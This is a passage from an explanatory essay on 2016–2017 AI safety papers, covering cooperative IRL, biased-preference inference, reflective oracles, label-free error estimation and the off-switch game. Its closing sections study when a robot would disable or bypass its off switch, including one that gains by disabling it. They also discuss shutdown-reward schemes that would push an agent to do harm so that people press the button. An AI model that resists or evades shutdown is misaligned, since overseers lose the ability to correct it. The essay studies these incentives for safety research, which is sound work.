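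The kitchen example also shows how the players can communicate through ordinary work. Suppose a sandwich needs two units of bread and one of meat, while tomato soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. A person who ignores the robot might begin her soup with bread, which doesn't help the robot identify the dish because both recipes use it. In the CIRL solution, she begins soup with tomatoes, which only the soup needs. The robot expects this, so it infers that she wants a sandwich if she does anything else. The CIRL pair made the right dish every time, while the robot that used IRL failed up to half the time.

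### Paperclips and staples

In apprenticeship learning, a person demonstrates a task and the robot then works alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as a CIRL game with a learning phase and a deployment phase. In their example, each phase is a single action. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts out considering every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human first makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips, and the robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

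Suppose the robot knows that the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when θ is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If it sees her make two staples, it concludes that θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. At θ = 1/6, 90 staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes 90 staples.

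Theorem 2 shows that in the deployment phase of any such game, the robot does best by maximising the mean of the reward functions it considers possible, weighted by its belief. In this example, this means acting as though θ were 1/6. No more evidence will arrive, so the robot has nothing to gain from waiting or asking, and its remaining uncertainty has no effect on what it does. Russell points out in his essay that this averaging is invalid when the robot can still learn more about the objective.

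If the human behaves as IRL assumes, she maximises only the reward from her own turn. She then makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. At exactly 0.5 all three choices are worth the same, and in the paper she makes one of each. The robot's best response is to make 90 of whatever she made two of, or 50 of each if she made one of each.

A human who knows that the robot will reply in this way is really choosing among three totals.

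| Human makes | Robot replies with | Worth in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92 × (1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 × θ |

Making one of each is better than making only staples when 51 is more than 92 × (1 − θ), which is when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. It is better than making only paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. She should therefore make one of each when θ is between those values, although an expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

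At θ = 0.49, for instance, the expert makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot then adds 90 staples worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she instead makes one paperclip and one staple, her turn is worth 1 and the robot's is worth 50, for a total of 51. Her own turn is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more.

This gives the robot no reason to change its reply. After seeing one of each, it now infers that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, with a mean of 0.5, so 50 of each is still the best choice. Each policy is therefore the best reply to the other, whereas the expert's policy is not the best reply to a robot that expects an expert. This is Theorem 3: in some apprenticeship games, the human does better by departing from expert demonstration, even when the robot interprets everything she does as expert demonstration.

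One such game is enough to prove the theorem, and the gain in this one is small. The band covers 11% of the possible values of θ. Teaching raises the total, averaged over all values of θ, from 69 to about 69.3.

A NIPS reviewer asked whether the result arises because the human and the robot have different abilities. In this example it does. If both had the same three options, the human's best choice would also be the robot's, so the robot would need only an expert demonstration to copy. Theorem 3 is still true, but the office example does not show how often the problem arises when a robot learns to do a task the same way the person does.

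The lesson for designers is that experienced users will adapt their demonstrations to how the robot learns. A system that assumes expert behaviour gives them a reason to violate that assumption.

### The grid experiment

In the experiment, both players have the same abilities. In the learning phase, the human steers the robot around a grid, starting from the middle, and the robot observes the path. In the deployment phase, the robot starts from a random cell and moves on its own, so it needs to know about more of the grid than a single efficient path would show.

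The reward depends on three or ten features. Each feature has a centre on the map, and its strength depends on the distance from that centre. The robot knows where the centres are but not how much the human values each feature, a weight that can be anything from −1 to 1.

In the paper's illustration, the expert walks straight to the cell with the highest reward and stays there. The robot learns little from this except which cell is best. The instructive path visits both areas of high reward, and from it the robot infers a reward function much closer to the true one.

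Computing the human's exact best reply would have been slow, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an approximation. Let φ(τ) be the feature totals along a path τ, and let φ_θ be the totals that the robot would expect, on average, from a person with reward parameter θ. The human chooses the path that maximises

φ(τ)ᵀθ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward she collects during the demonstration. The second is a penalty for showing the robot feature totals that differ from those the robot associates with her true preferences. The weight η sets how much reward she will sacrifice to be understood. The penalty works because a robot that uses IRL with this kind of reward tries to match the feature totals it has observed. The squared distance is an easier-to-compute substitute for the reward the robot will lose by misunderstanding her.

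The experiment compared expert and instructive demonstrations on 500 randomly chosen rewards. The robot always used maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that assumes people are more likely to choose better paths. The main measure was regret, or how much less reward the robot's policy earns than the best policy for the true reward. The other two measures were the distance between the inferred and true reward functions, and the KL divergence, which measures the difference between the distributions of paths predicted under those two rewards.

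Instructive demonstrations did better on all three. An analysis of variance gave F values above 962, with p below 0.0001. F compares the variation explained by the type of demonstration with the variation left over, so values this large are unlikely to arise by chance. F does not measure the size of the improvement, but the scores in Hadfield-Menell's dissertation show it. Lower scores are better throughout.

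| Features | Demonstration | Regret | KL divergence | Distance between rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Instructive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Instructive | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

Teaching removed almost all of the regret with three features and about three quarters with ten, even though with ten the inferred reward function was still nearly as far from the true one as before. A robot can apparently act fairly well if it gets only the important values right. The two secondary measures improved more with three features, which the paper attributes to three being easier to teach.

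The human in these tests was also an algorithm, and it knew how the robot learned. Nobody checked whether real people would choose such paths. The three measures leave out the reward that the human gives up while teaching. The results show that a robot learns much more from a well-designed lesson than from an expert performance, but not how much better off the human is overall.

A follow-up test varied λ, which sets how rational the robot assumes the human to be. At λ = 0, the robot expects random behaviour, and as λ grows, it expects behaviour closer to perfect. The instructive demonstrations led to the lowest regret at intermediate values of λ.

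A robot that allows for some human error gives the teacher more ways to show which preference she has, as the six-cell grid with the puddle illustrates. A perfect walker takes the dry route whether the penalty for getting wet is 2 or 200, so a robot that expects perfect behaviour cannot learn from that choice which penalty applies. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing either. With λ = 1, the robot expects someone with a penalty of 2 to take the dry route only 57% of the time, because the two routes are worth almost the same to her (7.29 and 7), and someone with a penalty of 200 to take it almost always. Seeing one dry walk therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 200 by about 1.75.

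### The need for coordination

An optimal pair of policies is the best the two players can do if they agree on a plan before the human learns θ. The coordinator in Theorem 1 makes this explicit by writing the rules for both of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues said that programming both actors this way is "clearly infeasible in reality", although they thought the calculation might help train people to be better teachers. They left for future work the question of how two independent actors arrive at matching policies, along with the case of several equally good pairs.

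In the office example, suppose the human and the robot have settled on a backward code, in which she makes two paperclips to ask for staples and two staples to ask for paperclips. If she wants only staples, making two paperclips earns her nothing, but the robot then makes 90 staples. Making two staples would earn her 2 points, but the robot would then make 90 useless paperclips. So she keeps to the code, and the robot has good reason to do the same. The backward code is stable, although on average it earns about one point less than the natural code.

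If she wants only staples and uses the natural code while the robot uses the backward one, she gets 2 staples and 90 paperclips instead of 92 staples.

Hadfield-Menell proved in his dissertation that such inferior but stable pairs exist in CIRL games, using a map with lava. The two possible humans differ only in whether they like lava, and the human gives her demonstration where lava makes no difference. Several routes there are equally good, so she can choose one to signal whether she likes lava. The robot will understand her if they both attach the same meaning to each route. The opposite meanings would work just as well if both used them, but if only the robot does, it will walk into the lava exactly when she hates it.

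In a discussion of equilibria in CIRL on the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested to Hadfield-Menell that a human with a keyboard could type out her reward function and leave the rest to the robot. Hadfield-Menell agreed that this could convey a great deal of information, but called it "an incredibly brittle solution", since a small mismatch between how she encodes her preferences and how the robot decodes them could make it do the reverse of what she wants. Imitation conveys less, but it relies only on people doing roughly what they want, so the size of their mistakes limits how badly the robot can go wrong.

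Coordination was still a research problem ten years later. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proved that a human and an assistant who learn separately can approach at least 63% of the best joint reward if the human also follows a prescribed algorithm.

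## The other main-track papers of 2016, and which paper came first

Three less-known papers by researchers with ties to long-term AI safety also appeared in main tracks in 2016. One is about people who choose badly, one is about agents that have to predict other agents as capable as themselves, and one is about estimating a model's error rate without the right answers. They are less closely linked to long-term risk than the papers on interruption and cooperative IRL. Whether they count as safety papers affects which paper came first.

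### Learning preferences from people's mistakes

In a CIRL game, a person may behave inefficiently on purpose, in order to teach. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), presented at AAAI in February 2016, examined how people behave inefficiently without meaning to.

Most IRL methods treat mistakes as random noise, but Evans and colleagues objected that many mistakes are systematic. If someone smokes every day while wishing she could stop, a method that models mistakes only as random will infer that she wants to smoke, and more observations of her will strengthen that inference.

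Their model allows for two kinds of systematic error. A person may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed shop is open. She may also discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient she is. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $100 today is worth 100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. When the same payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger one. On the 30th day, she changes her mind and takes the $100. The usual discount factor γ can't produce this reversal, because each extra day of waiting multiplies the value by the same γ.

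In the main example, someone walks to lunch on a small grid that has a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. The short route to the café passes the second donut shop. Suppose k = 1, a donut is worth 10 and the café is worth 18.

| Destination | Steps from start | Value at the start | Value one step before donut shop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut shop 1 | 7 | 10/8 = 1.25 | – |
| Donut shop 2 | 8 | 10/9 = 1.11 | 10/2 = 5 |
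| Café, short route | 10 | 18/11 = 1.64 | 18/4 = 4.5 |
| Café, long route | 12 | 18/13 = 1.38 | – |

Alice is "naive", meaning that she expects her later self to weigh the options as she does now. She sets off for the café by the short route, but one step from the donut shop she chooses a donut instead. Beth has the same preferences but is "sophisticated", meaning that she predicts her own later choices correctly. She knows the short route would end in a donut, which is worth only 1.11 to her at the start, so she takes the long route to the café.

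The algorithm does this reasoning in reverse, using Bayes' rule to calculate from the observed walk how probable each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, randomness and type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting) is. With a donut worth 10 and k = 1, Alice's walk fits any café value between 13.75 and 20. If the café were worth less, she would have gone straight to the first donut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second. A walk that ends at a donut shop can therefore be evidence that the walker prefers the café. Beth's detour has other explanations too. If it leads past a closed noodle shop, she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

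Because Alice and Beth are invented, their real preferences can't be checked, so Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm's conclusions with human judgments. In one experiment, 120 people saw two earlier walks to the café and then rated explanations of either Alice's walk or Beth's. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing any earlier walks. The same three kinds of explanation ranked highest for the participants and the model, and for both, false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above inconsistent planning.

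The last experiment was the most relevant to preferences. Fifty people saw someone choose donuts twice and the café once, then judged which the person preferred. The model gave a 59% probability that it was the café, and 54% of the people's answers were also the café, with a margin of 7 points either way. A model without inconsistent planning inferred that the person preferred donuts. Because the margin includes 50%, the experiment doesn't establish that most people would say the café, but it suggests that many people don't just count choices, since anyone who did would have said donuts.

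Agreement with human judges also doesn't prove that an inference is right, and Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard among their priorities. Another drawback is that when a model allows for more kinds of error, more sets of preferences fit the same behaviour. Evans and colleagues treated this as a reason to keep several explanations open, as the judges did.

### Agents that predict each other

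*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, presented at UAI in June 2016, solved a long-standing version of the difficulty a learner faces when its environment contains other learners. Jan Leike listed the Australian National University as his affiliation, and his co-authors, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, worked at MIRI.

The problem comes from game theory. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly, update their beliefs about each other by Bayes' rule and choose the best reply to those beliefs. They proved that such players come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing policy alone. The theorem requires each player's prior to give a nonzero probability to the policies the others actually follow. This condition is called the "grain of truth", and the theorem needs it because Bayes' rule cannot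 raise a probability of zero.

The requirement is easy to meet for a short list of policies. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but in a single round each does better by defecting. Suppose every policy on the list has the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", where t may be infinite. The best reply to such an opponent has the same form, so each player's real policy is on the other's list.

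Adding one familiar policy, tit for tat, can destroy this. A player using it cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), describes a player who thinks that her opponent probably always defects but might be playing tit for tat. Her best policy may be to defect until he cooperates and then play tit for tat, but that combined policy is not on the list. Adding it may make a further policy the best reply, and so on.

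Computation makes this harder because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it predicts, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other. If each could predict the other perfectly, one of them could look up the prediction about itself and do the opposite.

Leike and colleagues avoided this with a **reflective oracle**, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. The same can apply when the program might never produce an output.

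A program can query an oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were more than 1/2, then 1 − q would be less than 1/2, so the oracle would always have to answer no. That would make q zero, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out any q below 1/2. The oracle therefore avoids the paradox by answering yes with probability exactly 1/2.

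The same device lets an agent make decisions. Values lie between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions, α and β. It constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of α − value of β + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is more than 1/2. If α is better the answer is yes, if β is better it is no, and if they are equally good either answer will do. The agent is thus itself a program that uses the oracle, and so it belongs to the class of programs that its own prior covers. Leike and colleagues proved that this class contains every computable policy, along with the Bayes-optimal policy for every prior that a program with access to the oracle can approximate from below. Earlier solutions had covered only small examples such as the list of prisoner's dilemma policies.

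If the players know the game, there is a set of policies in which each is the best reply to the others. Bayesian players who must also learn the game can fail even with a grain of truth. In matching pennies, one player wins when two coins show the same side and the other wins when they differ. Suppose the first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails while the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second one third, although either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern. Neither will try if each began with a strong belief that leaving its routine would mean no reward ever again.

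Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable each now seems, and acts on it for a while, so the agent explores. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players do this, the probability that each is within any chosen margin of its best reply approaches 1. This holds in every computable game of the broad kind they considered, even if the players don't initially know they are in a game.

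They called the results "purely theoretical". No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but they gave an algorithm whose guesses converge on one. Nobody can tell how long it has to run before a given guess is close. A fuller treatment, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, did not appear until 2025, with Leike and Taylor among its authors. One of their co-authors described it in *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem* as in effect the journal version, which mostly spells out definitions and algorithms that the original left implicit.

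### Estimating error without labels

Developers usually measure a model's error on examples with known answers. Once the model is in use, those answers are missing, and the inputs may differ from the training data. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (NIPS, December 2016), Steinhardt and Liang showed how to estimate the error anyway, provided that the input divides into three "views" that are independent once the true class is fixed.

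For example, suppose each image shows a 0 or a 1, equally often, and three separate parts of the image each yield a guess at the digit. The guesses are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whichever digit is shown, and their errors are independent. The first two guesses agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. The first and third agree in 66% of cases, and the second and third in 62%. Anyone can measure these rates without knowing the right answers.

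To get from agreement to accuracy, write each accuracy as (1 + c)/2, so that c is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for perfection. Two guesses then agree with probability (1 + c₁c₂)/2. The three observed rates give c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.32 and c₂c₃ = 0.24. It follows that

c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so c₁ is 0.8 and the first guess is right 90% of the time. With only two views there would be a single product and no way to separate its factors.

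This is the **method of moments**, which sets averages measured from the data equal to formulas containing the unknowns, then solves for the unknowns. Dawid and Skene had the idea of judging classifiers by their agreement in 1979. Steinhardt and Liang extended it to losses that depend on how confident a model is, such as the log loss, which is higher when the model gave the right answer a lower probability. This required averages of triple products as well as pairs, but they did not have to model the full distribution of the scores. The number of examples required grows with the number of classes but not with the number of parameters in the model. In a June 2016 preprint, they put the growth at roughly the cube of the number of classes in practice.

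The equation for c₁ has a second solution, −0.8, in which all three guesses are usually wrong but agree with each other just as often. Unlabelled data therefore can't show whether the meanings of 0 and 1 have been swapped, so the method assumes that the model's classes still roughly match the true ones.

Shared errors are a more serious problem. Suppose the first two guesses are each right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes, while the third is right 70% of the time and errs independently. The products are then 1, 0.24 and 0.24, so c₁ = 1 and the estimated accuracy of the first guess is 100%. Steinhardt and Liang called the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework and left open how much dependence an estimate could tolerate.

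Their experiments used data built to satisfy the assumption. They combined three handwritten images of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, and then altered the brightness of the test images by increasing amounts. The estimates stayed close to the true error. They also used the method to retrain the model on unlabelled test images. The retrained model did worse than the original when the change in brightness was small, but when the change was large, it did almost as well as a model trained on labelled images with the altered brightness.

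### Krakovna's list

Krakovna's list from the same month had two main-conference papers, "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" and a paper on safe exploration. She also named two earlier papers from UAI, "Safely Interruptible Agents" and the grain-of-truth paper. She noted that most of the NIPS papers were about IRL and hoped for "more varied safety material" the following year.

Most of IRL's dominance comes from the workshop papers. Krakovna filed three of the four under IRL, but only one of the two from the main conference. If the work of Evans and colleagues counts as IRL, two of the six main-track papers discussed here for 2016 were about it. Krakovna did not list Steinhardt and Liang's paper, although it appeared in the same main track and was supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute also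 published her list, so people close to the field evidently had different views of what belonged in it.

The safe exploration paper is right on that boundary. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) considered a rover on unknown terrain. Every cell of the terrain has a safety value that must stay above a threshold, and nearby cells have similar values. For example, if one cell is known to be at least 3 units above the threshold, and the value changes by at most 1 unit per metre, every cell within 3 metres is safe too. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, sends the rover to a cell only if the cell is very probably safe and the rover can reach it and return through safe cells.

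Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the rover explores everything it can safely reach, up to a set tolerance, without entering an unsafe cell or getting stuck. They assumed that its moves have known, certain results and that it starts somewhere safe. SafeMDP addresses the danger of permanent damage, while Orseau and Armstrong's theorem about Q-learning excludes environments where that can happen. But Turchetta and colleagues motivated the work with robots that might break themselves or their surroundings, so the paper belongs to long-term safety because of its subject, not its motivation.

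### A call to arms from 1994

Researchers had published on harmful machines in a main track long before 2016. In *The First Law of Robotics*, presented at AAAI, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how to stop an agent from doing harm while carrying out an order. In one scenario, a program told to reduce disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files. In another, a robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. Russell's later point about ignored variables applies to both cases, because the orders mention only the disk or the hole.

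They proposed two kinds of constraint for a planning program. A "dont-disturb" constraint is a condition that the agent must never newly violate, such as "every file is either on tape or still on the disk", and it overrides direct orders. A "restore" constraint is a condition that the agent should restore when it finishes, for example by recompressing files it had to open, but orders override it. Before adding an action to a plan, the program checks the action's effects against every dont-disturb constraint. If deleting a file would violate one, the program can copy the file to tape first or look for another way to free space. If neither works, it refuses the order.

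The method covers only harms that someone has thought to write down, so Soares's objection to patching goals one at a time applies to it. It also assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the world and that nothing else changes it. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged raising more questions than they answered, and described their main contribution as a call to arms.

### Which paper came first

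All of these papers appeared in the main track of a conference. AAAI lists Evans and colleagues' paper among its technical papers on cognitive modelling, and Weld and Etzioni's appeared in the 1994 proceedings under planning. "Corrigibility", the 2015 paper on shutdown, does not qualify because it appeared in a workshop. The remaining disagreement is about the papers' motives and which sources count as evidence of them.

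| Paper | Main track | Concern stated in the paper | Evidence from outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld and Etzioni | AAAI 1994 | Autonomous agents that do harm while obeying orders | – |
| Evans and colleagues | AAAI, February 2016 | Systems that must act on people's values | Safety grant |
| Orseau and Armstrong | UAI, June 2016 | Agents, even "superintelligent" ones, that resist shutdown | Armstrong's institutes |
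| Leike and colleagues | UAI, June 2016 | An open problem about learning in games | MIRI's announcement |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | NIPS, December 2016 | Value alignment | Krakovna's list |
| Steinhardt and Liang | NIPS, December 2016 | Reliable machine learning | Safety grant and workshop |
| Turchetta and colleagues | NIPS, December 2016 | Damage by exploring robots | Krakovna's list |

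"Safely Interruptible Agents" came first among these if a paper must discuss the danger of AI much more capable than today's. Orseau and Armstrong raise the concern about superintelligent agents and shutdown in their introduction. Weld and Etzioni arguably meet the same test, because they wrote that their question would become more pressing with "more powerful, complex, and autonomous artifacts". But that is a remark in their conclusion, and their examples and methods concern software of the early 1990s. Their paper is the earliest on this list if any harm by autonomous agents counts.

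If evidence from funders or authors is enough to count a paper as long-term AI safety, Evans and colleagues' paper was the first of 2016, by four months. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) describes Evans's work on IRL as part of an effort to make machines act in accordance with human values. The grain-of-truth paper also qualifies by this standard, because MIRI valued reflective oracles for studying generally intelligent agents that model each other. So does the paper by Steinhardt and Liang, who helped organise a NIPS workshop that CSER, a research centre on existential risk in Cambridge, described as a venue for AI safety papers.

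This looser test doesn't identify a clear first paper. If the grain-of-truth paper counts because its theory might help with advanced AI, we would also have to consider Leike and Marcus Hutter's 2015 UAI paper on whether the idealised agent AIXI is computable, and probably earlier papers too.

The stricter test is a better way to judge how reviewers received the field, because double-blind review was meant to stop them from considering the authors' institutes and funders. Reviewers of the grain-of-truth paper were judging a result in game theory, while those who accepted "Safely Interruptible Agents" had at least read a sentence about superintelligence.

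## August 2017: the off-switch game and robot obedience at IJCAI

The robot in a cooperative IRL game is unsure what the human wants. In *The Off-Switch Game*, the same four Berkeley researchers next asked whether that uncertainty would lead the robot to let the human switch it off (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). They reduced the question to a game in which the robot and the human each make one decision.

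People had argued informally about the off switch for decades. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Some later commentators saw no difficulty, because they thought a machine would have no reason to resist unless somebody had programmed it to preserve itself. Omohundro had argued that it would have a reason even without such programming, and Russell summarized his point by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The off-switch game gives conditions under which each side is right.

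### One decision, three moves

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, where U can be positive or negative. The human knows U, but she can't write down her preferences completely, so the robot has only a probability distribution over U. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which includes disabling the off switch or bypassing her in any other way. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her what it proposes to do and wait for her decision.

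| Robot's move | She presses the switch | She lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |

As in cooperative IRL, the robot's only aim is to get the best result for her. Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the action go ahead when it is worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max{E[U], 0}

The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the robot's better alternative, either acting or switching itself off. The robot should wait when Δ is positive.

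### A human who never errs

A rational human lets the action go ahead if U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. Theorem 1 of the paper states that with such a human Δ is never negative. It is strictly positive if the robot thinks that U could be either above or below 0. The formula becomes

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0) }

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, the human approves the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The incentive Δ is 6 − 2 = 4, which is also the smaller of the two terms in the formula, 6 and 4.

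This is an instance of a standard result in decision theory, that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average, because he can always ignore it. By waiting, the robot in effect learns whether U is positive before anything happens, and in the example that information is worth 4 points. The robot also has no reason to switch itself off, since waiting for a rational human is never worth less than 0.

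The theorem holds however confident the robot is, but the incentive to wait shrinks as its confidence grows. If the action is good with probability 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9, so Δ is 0.1. The game has no penalty for waiting. With a penalty of even 0.2 points, this robot would do better to bypass her.

### A human who sometimes errs

Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability e, whatever is at stake. In the first example, waiting is then worth

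0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Acting is still worth 2, so the robot should wait if e is below 0.4 and bypass her if e is higher. The robot's best guess is to act, which is wrong with probability 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as here, the robot should defer to her only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. As the robot learns, people therefore have to err less often for it to defer to them. A robot that is 99% sure, for example, should bypass anyone who errs more than once in a hundred decisions.

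A corollary covers a robot that is certain of U. If it knows that the action is worth 10, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − e), which is less than 10 for any e above zero. If it knows that the action is worth −10, it should switch itself off, because the human might let it go ahead by mistake. Waiting is optimal only if she never errs, and even then it ties with the best alternative. (The formula printed with the corollary has its two cases the wrong way round, but the conclusion is correct.) A robot of the conventional design takes its reward function as given, so it is certain of U and has a reason to disable its switch as soon as it expects any human error.

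The corollary requires the robot to be certain what the action is worth, not just what the person prefers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot might know a person's utility function exactly and still lack a fact that the person has. A car that knows how much its owner hates being late may not know that the bridge ahead is closed, so the off switch would still be useful to both of them.

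### A Gaussian belief and a noisy human

People are less likely to err when more is at stake. The paper therefore also considers a "noisily rational" human, who lets the action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows her choices become random. With β = 1, she lets through an action worth −1 about 27% of the time, but one worth −5 less than 1% of the time. The robot's belief about U is now a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Theorem 2 splits the incentive to wait into two parts:

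Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, the rate at which her probability of approving rises with U. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess, either by stopping an action it expected to be good or by approving one it expected to be bad. The first term is the gain from her choices depending on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the average loss her overruling would cause if it were unrelated to U.

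With μ = 1, σ = 2 and β = 1, the human overrules the robot with probability 0.352 and the average slope is 0.1405, so Δ = 4 × 0.1405 − 1 × 0.352 = 0.21. Acting at once has an expected value of 1. The next table shows other values of β for the same belief.

| β | Chance that she lets through an action worth −1 | Value of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 27% | 1.21 | 0.21 |
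| 2 | 38% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 44% | 0.79 | −0.21 |

For this kind of human, the robot does better by waiting exactly when β is less than σ²/(2|μ|), which is 2 in the table. To see why when μ is positive, compare two possible actions, a good one worth x and a bad one worth −x. Waiting gives a different result from acting only if she presses the switch, which saves x points if the action is bad and loses x if it is good. Under the robot's belief, the good action is exp(2μx/σ²) times as likely as the bad one. She is exp(x/β) times as likely to stop the bad action as the good one. Waiting is better if the second factor is larger, which is true whenever 1/β is larger than 2μ/σ², whatever the value of x.

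The paper's example of a human whom the robot should bypass is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car is nearly certain that it should keep driving safely, so σ is small, and the toddler's β is very high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for the car to show her a big red off switch, because even if something were wrong with the car, she would be unlikely to understand the problem or respond sensibly. They add that this point is about reasoning ability and wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

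### The cost of too much uncertainty

A designer can make a robot defer more by making it more uncertain, but this can lead to worse results when people err. In the first example, suppose the human is wrong 45% of the time. Acting is worth 2 points and waiting only 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, so the robot should act. But if its designer has made it believe that good and bad outcomes are equally likely, it will calculate that acting is worth 0 and waiting 0.5. It will therefore wait, and score half a point less on average than if it had acted.

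Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who builds a robot for a population of customers, each of whom has a noisy estimate of what the robot's action is worth to her. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian calculation. Raising its uncertainty further strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers concluded that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

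Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also named a limitation that matters more for safety. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Suppose she errs 10% of the time, so that waiting is worth 5. If the robot can disable the switch, consult another source that is wrong only 5% of the time and then decide for itself, it gets 5.5. In the preprint, they also planned to study whether a robot would manipulate the human. They expected the link to the value of information to remove any incentive to mislead her, but did not prove this. Later work varied the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allowed any belief distribution, and Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argued that an uncertain agent might not value learning.

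### Comparison with utility indifference

Soares and colleagues had approached the same problem by adjusting an agent's reward for shutting down. The simplest method is a fixed reward for obeying the shutdown button. If the reward is too low, the agent will use resources to prevent the button from being pressed, and if it is too high, the agent will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by deliberately doing harm until its programmers press it. Utility indifference was meant to balance these two incentives.

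Soares and colleagues illustrate a drawback of indifference with an agent that writes control software for the heavy machinery on a building site. They prove that the agent would not accept any inconvenience to make the machines stop when somebody presses the button. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot has a reason to preserve the switch. In the first example, with a rational human, it would accept a loss of up to 4 points to repair a broken switch, because waiting is worth 6 and acting without her is worth 2.

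The robot has this incentive because it treats a press of the off switch as evidence. If it instead treated the human as a part of the environment that approves at random 70% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so the robot would act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called Orseau and Armstrong's result on learning under interruption complementary to their own.

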